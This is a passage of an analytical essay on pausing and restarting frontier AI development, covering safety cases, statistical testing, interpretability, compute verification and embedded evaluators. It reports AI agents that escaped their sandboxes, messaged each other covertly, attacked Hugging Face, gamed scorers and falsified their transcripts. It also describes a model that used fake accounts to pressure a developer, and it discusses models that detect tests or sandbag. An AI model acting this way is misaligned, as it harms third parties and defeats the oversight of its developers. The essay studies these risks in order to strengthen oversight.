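Cruise soon changed the software on 950 cars to prevent the same manoeuvre after a crash, but this could not restore the DMV's trust in what the company told it. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash. In 2024 it began a staged return in the Bay Area, starting with human drivers who mapped the streets. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, before Cruise had regained its driverless permits.

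In November 2026, California imposed a much narrower halt on Waymo, barring its driverless cars from freeways but letting them keep running on city streets. Several of the cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

The evidence needed to lift such a narrow ban can also be narrow. Waymo can stage a road closure on a test track and show whether its cars obey it, much as mechanics could check the bolts on Boeing's door plugs. Meanwhile, city driving continues to produce data, though not about how the cars behave at freeway speeds.

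Under the permit system, the DMV still had discretion to decide when it was satisfied with Cruise. But Cruise knew before the crash who could stop its cars and on what grounds, and afterwards it knew how to apply to put them back on the road, whereas Anthropic had to find out most of this by negotiating.

### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its work after AI agents misbehaved inside the company. It had been running ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can exploit software flaws, on several models with weaker safeguards than the versions customers use. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access.

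Some agents had already broken out of these limits during earlier training through a shared internal service for installing software. They used it to leave each other messages and reach the internet, and by 4 July they had overloaded it. OpenAI's security team blocked one route the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The company then resumed the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that by 8 July, the day it finished the rebuild, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

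The tests resumed after the security team repaired the faults it knew about. Another team had noticed messages between agents, as well as forbidden internet access, in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not understand how much this mattered. The repairs fixed a damaged service but did not address the agents' tendency to look for ways around their limits.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

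Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks and were trying to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone on general release two days before the attack began, also took part. Testing whether the public can safely use a model does not show whether its developer can safely run it internally with weaker safeguards.

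OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, eight days after the attack started. The company began stopping the ExploitGym tests, locked away the research model's weights and delayed training runs for its frontier models. Unlike the June suspension, this halt affected development. It was also voluntary, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. The incident later became one of Amodei's reasons for wanting to pace AI development.

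OpenAI promised to isolate its test environments better, restrict access to the internet and to model weights, and use more compute to monitor agents' reasoning. It also promised stricter alignment requirements at every stage of a model's life. These are sensible responses, but they would need a standard of success to serve as restart conditions. Better monitoring, for example, could mean catching half of all unauthorised messages or nearly all of them.

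Wijk and colleagues did not assess whether these measures were adequate, because OpenAI's planned fixes were outside the scope of their investigation. They spent six days at the company, took no payment apart from free use of its models, and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

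The transcripts were not entirely reliable. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read them to check how each task had been solved, so they looked for ways to falsify them. Some learned to make it look as if they had run a different command. Wijk and colleagues found falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. The agents under investigation at OpenAI had therefore altered some of the evidence themselves, whereas inspectors at Davis-Besse had to allow for false records from the company.

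## Can today's tests show that resuming AI development would be safe?

Tests can show that an AI model is dangerous much more easily than they can show that it is safe, because one bad run proves that it can misbehave. Even a hundred good runs show only that the model behaved well in the situations the testers tried. Anyone who wants to resume AI development needs evidence that models are safe, including models that nobody has built yet.

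### Inside an AI safety case

A safety case for an AI model starts with a claim, such as that the model will almost certainly not cause a catastrophe while the company's own staff use it. Developers can argue that the model is incapable of the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model is aligned and so would not try. Any one of these arguments would be enough if developers were certain of it. For example, a model that can't find software flaws won't break into a power company's network, whatever its aims. Nor will a more capable model if it never tries. In practice, developers are unsure of all three arguments, so they combine them.

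Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a worked example, in which the company concludes from eight claims about misalignment that the risk in high-stakes settings is low. Anyone using the report to decide on a restart would still have to judge whether a low risk of catastrophe was acceptable.

The incapability claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, broadly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The usual evidence is a set of tasks that the model fails, but testers are running out of tasks that are hard enough. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier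 research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it seemed to be in line with the existing trend. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's report, notes that the company's own best task-based tests of AI research ability had also stopped being hard enough.

When developers run out of test tasks, they turn to softer evidence such as surveys. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how people used Claude Opus 4.6 to support an earlier claim that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that the survey had too few respondents and badly framed questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any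 public report of Opus 4.6 automating a key field. A halted model would have no such record of public use.

Anthropic's safeguards against misalignment include programs that review what its agents have done, sandboxes that limit what an agent can reach, checks on changes to code, and classifiers that block dangerous actions. The company thinks these would be "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain circumstances. It thinks they would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from misalignment that is unknown and affects the model's behaviour generally.

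The best evidence for a safeguard comes from people who try hard to defeat it. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks in the classifiers that guard against biological weapons. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic compared the system's results with those of bug bounties, which pay outsiders for jailbreaks. It aimed for the system to match everything that hundreds of bounty hunters could find together, and declared the goal met in October. This is useful evidence about human attackers, but it doesn't show how well a monitor would catch a misaligned model that understood how the monitor worked.

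A safeguard also has to be running to work. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* cites a case where agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Testing the classifiers or the monitor would not have found either problem.

Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, general misalignment that nobody has found. It gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the way it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. It says two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely".

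The conclusion is therefore stronger than any of the reasons for it. Several weak pieces of evidence can together support a strong conclusion, but not if they could all be wrong for the same reason, as these could. If a model can hide misalignment from the alignment tests, earlier models may have done so too, which would make experience with them much less reassuring. The same ability would also help a model get past monitors and conceal what it can do. Suppose the incapability, safeguard and alignment arguments each had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in 1,000 if they were independent, but close to 1 in 10 if they usually failed together.

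Anthropic acknowledges several of these weaknesses, including the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes. It also included Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch mistakes in the reasoning but adds little if the worry is that Claude is misaligned.

### Why METR thought the risk was low

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with that conclusion as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called Anthropic's document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that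 Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Closer study might have raised or lowered their confidence in the safeguards.

Today's tests are reassuring mainly because current models are too weak to evade their monitors, and that will change as models improve. A model's successor may be able to evade them even if the company trains both models in the same way and watches both with the same tools. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the models of summer 2025 at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

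It is also hard to tell when the argument no longer holds. Anthropic uses an early-warning threshold for models that could speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had far more access to company data for this review than for the one in October. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

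Showing that current models lack dangerous abilities is therefore a poor basis for lifting a halt altogether. People want to resume development to build more capable models, and the argument stops working once those models can do the dangerous tasks. It could still support one step of a staged restart. If the strongest existing model clearly fails at the dangerous tasks, a regulator could allow a slightly stronger one and then test again. This approach requires tasks that models still fail, and it would not work if abilities jumped suddenly, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own assessment.

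### How many clean trials are enough?

Once a model is capable of serious harm, testers have to show that it will almost never do it. Suppose it fails in a fraction *p* of trials. The chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would have given a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The boundary is where (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or, taking logarithms, *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the boundary is at

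*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in a million, they need about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails.

Testers can find a common fault in a small number of runs. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, tested the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 with internet access and without Anthropic's usual protections against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Nine failures were enough to reveal a serious problem, but if all 43 runs had gone well, the true failure rate could still have been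 about 7 per cent.

Even a failure rate of one in a million may be far too high. A model that carried out 100 million tasks a day would fail 100 times a day at that rate. That might be tolerable if a failure meant a rude answer, but not if it meant an attack on a hospital's computers.

The trials also have to be independent. Testers could reach three million trials by running each of 300 scenarios 10,000 times. But if the model does much the same thing every time a scenario is repeated, those trials provide little more evidence than 300 would, and the upper limit testers can put on the failure rate is closer to 1 in 100.

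A large number of records can also mislead, because a record counts as a trial only if the model had a chance to fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company found four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That is a rate of less than one in 100 million if every transcript counts as a trial, but an automated first scan flagged only 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those, so the count also depends on how many incidents Claude missed. An earlier search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access, including the one containing the fourth incident.

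### When tests differ from real use

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini set out the classic argument about the limits of such testing in their 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered software such as an airliner's flight controls, for which designers aimed at less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody could demonstrate this reliability by running the software and waiting. They also calculated that when a program has run without failure, an observer with no prior opinion about it should give it only about a one in two chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. After a thousand hours without failure, the observer should therefore have modest confidence in the next thousand hours and almost none in the next billion.

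Those calculations assume that each kind of situation is as common in the tests as it will be in real use. If it isn't, extra trials may be worthless. A car that completes three million test drives on dry roads may still skid on ice. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence, such as good development methods, backup systems or mathematical proof, could make up for the limits of testing. They concluded that it could not justify the extreme levels of confidence that some designers wanted.

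For ordinary software, making tests resemble real use mainly takes effort. Engineers can feed data recorded on real flights to the flight controls, and the software has no way to treat the test differently from a flight, whereas frontier models often recognise when they are being tested.

### Models that recognise tests

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can also often tell when someone is testing them, and may then give the answers the testers expect.

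A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave any differently, but testers can't assume this, and the effect on the statistics could be large. A model might always behave well when it suspects a test, suspect one in 96 per cent of trials, and never suspect one in real use. Only 120,000 of three million clean trials would then contain any information about real use. The failure rate in real use could be as high as 1 in 40,000, rather than 1 in a million if every trial counted. Testers would need 75 million clean trials to lower that limit to 1 in a million.

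Even that calculation is optimistic, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down. If it silently recognised the other 4 per cent as tests too, no number of clean trials would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. If the model suspected a test just as often in ordinary work, tests would be a better guide to real use, but its good behaviour might last only as long as it believed somebody was checking.

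In the UK AISI incident, Mythos 5 used fake accounts during testing to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and UK AISI both investigated and found newer models less aggressive than Mythos 5, but they disagree about whether training improved or the newer models detected that they were being tested. The test results fit both explanations, and only better training would be a reason to let development resume.

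Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. In the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own transcripts, its evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had left Claude connected to the open internet, and it broke into real systems. More realistic tests would be harder for a model to recognise, but they might also make it easier for a model to dismiss a real situation as a test.

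Tests of ability have related problems. UK AISI gave one model a hacking test that an accidental setup error had made impossible to solve. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to get into the institute's testing systems, and set off a security alert. The institute treats its counts of cheating as minimums, since its monitor may miss some cases. Successful cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution. Deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging, hides a model's abilities and could make a false argument from incapability look sound.

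If passing alignment tests were the only condition for restarting, developers would have a strong reason to keep adjusting a model until it passed, and the adjustments might teach it to recognise the tests instead of behaving better elsewhere. A regulator could reduce this problem by measuring how often the model recognises tests and rejecting the results if the rate exceeds some limit. It could also ask for evidence from the model's ordinary work. According to AIAIAI.FYI, OpenAI already monitors its models during training and internal use and runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour. But a company can collect such evidence only by using the model, so somebody would first have to decide what limited use was safe enough to allow.

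### What can interpretability add?

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a model is doing by studying its activations, the numbers it computes while it works, instead of the words it produces. If they could read these numbers reliably, they could check whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised that it was being tested. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tried a version of this on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found patterns in the activations connected with recognising artificial situations and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that at least some of its good behaviour had depended on recognising that the situations were artificial.

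Such methods are increasingly needed because the reasoning that models write down is becoming less informative. Companies often monitor an agent by having another model read the reasoning it writes as it works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

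Lindsey's December 2026 update explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. The team used to aim mainly to understand fully how models work, by breaking them into parts that people can interpret. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

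Anthropic's team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. The company now bases some of its monitors for models in use on tools of this kind. Investigators also use these tools to work out why a model misbehaved, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

For a restart decision, interpretability is much more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If a monitor finds that a model planned to deceive its testers, that is a strong reason not to restart. If the monitor finds nothing, the model may be honest, or the monitor may have missed its deception. Researchers can measure how often a tool misses deception they have deliberately trained into a model, but they can't be sure that deception that arose on its own would look the same. A complete account of the model's workings would remove much of this doubt,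 but producing one has proved difficult.

### Should safety cases decide the pace?

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an essay published by the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues against relying on safety cases to control the pace of AI development. Under the system Westover describes, a company must argue convincingly that a model will not cause harm or escape human control before deploying it. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company must halt development until it has addressed their concerns.

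Westover thinks it would be a mistake to wait for a test to show danger before stopping, even if auditors had a perfect test of whether deploying a model would directly cause harm. Somebody could steal a company's methods and build a dangerous model that the company had never deployed. Waiting might also leave too little time to stop. Governments would have less time to negotiate a joint halt, and rivals would trust a promise to stop later less than an actual slowdown now. Companies would also have a reason to avoid tests in which their models might do something alarming.

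According to Westover, nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on their judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and would probably approve dangerous models. The companies would then carry on as before, but with official approval. Westover also worries that auditors might favour some companies, or stop development for so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

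As a stopgap, Westover would prefer simpler rules. Companies might have to wait six months before using a new model for AI research, for instance, or do that research without any model made after January 2026. Governments could also ban spending on compute for AI research, or cap it at 10 per cent of its level at the end of 2026.

These are persuasive reasons to slow down before a safety case fails, but less persuasive reasons to leave safety cases out. Regulators in other fields also make decisions based on imperfect cases. The NRC, for example, let Davis-Besse restart without an agreed measure of good safety culture. Writing the argument down still helps because critics can see which parts are weak. Jurkovic and colleagues could identify how much Anthropic's case depended on its models' limited capabilities because Anthropic had also set out its other arguments.

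The comparison with Davis-Besse is limited. The NRC was unsure about the plant's managers, but it understood how the reactor worked and could inspect the new vessel head. With a frontier model, the behaviour of the system itself is also uncertain. An AI safety case with a gap in its alignment argument is more like a reactor safety case in which nobody knows whether the control rods will work.

Simpler rules also require judgements about risk. Somebody has to choose six months instead of two, or 10 per cent of compute instead of none, and the right choice depends on how dangerous the next models are likely to be. Westover accepts that risk assessment is important for setting the pace, and wants governments to base their decisions partly on the risk of deploying particular models, but objects to treating today's assessment methods as a sufficient basis for those decisions.

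The simpler rules also leave open how the restrictions would end. Westover wants an international ban until there is a science of how to build powerful AI safely. Once people believed they had such a science, they would still need a safety case showing that it applied to the systems developers wanted to build.

Until then, a government could use both kinds of rule but let auditors use safety cases only to stop or delay a model. A fixed wait or a compute cap would apply however good the company's argument was, and auditors could add to the delay but not shorten it. A weak safety case that fooled the auditors would then do less damage, because it would not let the company move any faster. As with any fixed wait, though, companies would gain nothing from safer designs.

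## How could outsiders check the pause and the evidence for ending it?

Fixed waits and safety cases both depend on outsiders knowing what AI companies are doing. During a pause, outsiders would have to check that every developer had stopped the forbidden work. Before it ended, they would also have to check that the restart condition had been met, which requires quite different evidence.

To check that developers have stopped, outsiders would mostly need to find their chips and learn what they are being used for. A UN brief (2025) explains that compute suits this purpose because it is measurable and few companies have enough of it to build frontier models. An inspector could establish that a data centre was not training a forbidden model, even without knowing whether that model would have been safe.

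The evidence for a restart condition such as "researchers know how to keep these models under control" lies in the models, in the records of how a company trained and tested them, and in what its staff know, not in the chips. The grid operator could tell from a meter that Davis-Besse was shut, but NRC inspectors had to examine equipment and interview employees to judge whether the plant was ready to run.

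### Finding the chips

Under Plan S, the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, about half its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the 16 would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, the level at which Plan S requires approval. They would take about two years to reach 10^24, above which the treaty bans training. But a hundred such clusters could reach 10^24 in a week if somebody managed to link them efficiently, so inspectors can't ignore small clusters.

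Inspectors could combine several methods.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | New chips that disappear between the factory and a declared data centre | Chips sold before the registry began, and what owners do with their chips | Feasible soon for new chips, because few companies make them |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared chips on the site and, with enough access, forbidden training | Sites that nobody has declared or found | Feasible now, but intrusive |
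| Power monitoring | Large undeclared sites | Small sites, and often the difference between training and serving customers | Feasible now for large sites |
| On-chip reporting | Whether chips are training a model or running an existing one | Chips without the feature, or with a version that somebody has disabled | Needs much more development and testing |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects, false records and research that needs few chips | Small teams whose members stay loyal or are afraid to talk | Feasible now where the law protects staff |

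Anyone cheating on a large scale would have to evade most of these methods at once. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s would need roughly 140 megawatts of electricity, about as much as 100,000 American homes use. Its owners would also have to buy the chips without leaving records and employ a large staff without anyone revealing the secret. A small cluster would be harder to detect from its power use, since sixteen chips use only about as much as 20 homes.

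The main gap in a registry is chips already in use. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police look for them using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power data and challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspect sites).

Most proposals let the public keep using existing models, so inspectors who find a chip would still have to determine whether it is being used for that or for training. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. They hope engineers will later build tamper-resistant reporting into the chips, which would allow more uses with fewer visits.

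Another approach is to attach recording devices to the cables between chips. The devices would copy small samples of the traffic, and inspectors would check whether these matched the work the operator had declared. The operator could not predict which cable the devices would sample, or when. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on such a system, invites critics to look for flaws in the design before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory. The method therefore needs more testing before two governments could rely on it.

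### Disclosing how companies use their compute

A cap on AI research needs finer checks than a ban on large training runs, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD). Companies would regularly publish how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. The company would take three steps:

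1. **Logging.** It records every job in a database, with the type of job and the number of chip-hours it used. Depending on the type, the entry also includes details such as who ran the job, which model did the work and whether the results feed into training.
2. **Classification.** It converts different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. Staff and AI models then sort the jobs by whether they help to make models more capable, and the company estimates how much of its compute is idle.
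3. **Disclosure.** It publishes the share of compute that went to each purpose.

Larsen and Dean illustrate this with an imaginary company that moves most of its compute out of capabilities research (work that makes models more capable). The shares of compute they give don't quite add up to 100 per cent.

| Purpose | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
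| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company keeps as many chips busy as before and has more than twice as much compute to sell to customers, so it might accept this more readily than a full pause. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself extremely fast, by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or Plan S.

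A cap of this kind limits capabilities research to a share of the company's compute, so the permitted amount grows whenever the company buys more chips. If its total compute doubled every year, a company that cut capabilities research from 64 to 15 per cent would be using as much compute for that research as before after about two years. A regulator that wanted a longer delay would have to keep lowering the percentage or set the cap in chip-hours.

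The auditor has to catch a company that obeys a limit on some of its chips and hides or misreports what it does with the rest. One useful check is whether the company's logs cover all of its ch、ip time. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. If the logs cover only 65 million, including idle time, the company has to explain the other 7 million. This check requires a reliable count of the company's chips, including those it rents, which a registry could provide.

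The auditor would also have to check the labels. If 1 per cent of jobs had a false label, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 times in 100, though the auditor would still have to recognise it. The same logs could help to enforce a waiting period, because they record which model did each piece of internal work. An auditor could search them for research done by a new model before that period ended.

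### False labels and small experiments

A company under a cap would have a strong reason to describe capabilities research as safety research, and the label would sometimes be partly true. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make the model safer, but it also makes it more useful for building its successor.

Larsen and Dean deal with this by counting any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit that the definition has many borderline cases, but think its exact wording matters little as long as companies can't make large gains in capability with compute assigned to another category. This is the right way to err if the aim is to slow development. But some of the most useful safety research would then have to compete for the same 15 per cent as everything else, and a company in a hurry might cut it first.

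Research that needs few chips is harder to control. A researcher can work out a better training method on paper and try it on a small model, and no power meter will reveal that. Plan S therefore bans some research directly. Scher and colleagues would enforce the ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers. These methods can work; for example, a tip-off led Japan's regulator to question the earthquake data for the Hamaoka nuclear plant. But if AI agents do most of the research, a secret project may involve very few people who could report it.

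One good reply is that a better method produces a dangerous model only when somebody uses it to train one, which still takes many chips. Another is that large teams of AI agents also use a lot of compute, and under VCAD the company would log their work. Neither reply holds indefinitely, because a banned discovery could reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model so far that inspectors could no longer find the chips.

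### Checking a rival country

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) explains that governments may be unwilling to sign an agreement unless they can tell whether others are complying. But the checks could reveal secrets. Chinese inspectors in an American data centre might learn how a company trains its models or see its customers' data, and American inspectors could do the same in China. A chip registry would also show the United States how well its export controls were working. Scher and colleagues count the risk of leaking sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

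Engineers hope to reduce this drawback with equipment that reports only whether the operator has broken a rule. Cryptographers are also working on proofs that would let an inspector confirm, without seeing the data or the model, that a training run followed a declared plan. Much of this technology does not exist yet, and nobody has tested most of the rest against a determined government.

Until the technology for inspecting what AI chips are doing is ready, governments could choose a cruder halt that is easier to check. If a treaty required a data centre to switch off completely, inspectors could check compliance with a power meter and an occasional visit. They need to see inside the machines mainly because a pause would let people keep using AI. Each government would also keep its own satellites and spies, so it would not have to rely entirely on joint inspections. A secret cluster of a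 few hundred chips might still escape all these checks.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders have usually tested AI models only after training, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A model may do harm while its developer is using it internally, long before release. The risk also depends on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a finished model may recognise that it is being tested.

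Amodei wants every frontier company to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

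Anthropic began to carry out this proposal in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team had six members and that Anthropic gave them equipment and a workspace.

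From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much faster the company was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on compute, staffing and the use of AI. It concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as in an earlier period, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Safety is harder to measure than speed, so a review of this length may not be enough to judge whether a company has met a restart condition.

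### What evaluators may see and publish

This kind of access can correct a misleading public account. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

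Anthropic can remove non-public information from what METR publishes, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the pace of progress. METR is allowed to say that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material. Readers can therefore tell that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what it showed. A government deciding on a restart could demand the full evidence, but a rival government would probably not get it.

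OpenAI's evaluators work under tighter limits. Altman promised employee-like access in September, but in November OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will study models' internal activity.

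Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team may talk freely to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, but must involve the company before any substantive conversation with others. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no standards yet, that the company expected to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators could ask to speak to more people.

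According to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company hold back a true and damaging account that only its staff can give. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

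### Independence

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

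METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence in published reviews even where it accepted the company's conclusions, which is some evidence of its independence. It takes no compensation from Anthropic except free use of its models. Few people outside the companies know enough to do this work, so a ban on all social ties to the companies would exclude many of the best evaluators.

Independence may be harder to judge when an evaluator has a commercial interest. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

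Oversight can still work when the industry pays for it. The NRC gets most of its budget from fees paid by the companies it regulates, but a plant's owner can't choose its inspectors or send them away. Bank supervisors are similarly protected because they work for public authorities with a legal right to see a bank's records and order changes. Even these powers don't guarantee success. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had found serious weaknesses but did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. Without such legal powers, METR would have to rely on publicity or Anthropic's cooperation.

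### The White House Accord

The leading American companies have made one joint commitment to outside checks. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

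1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
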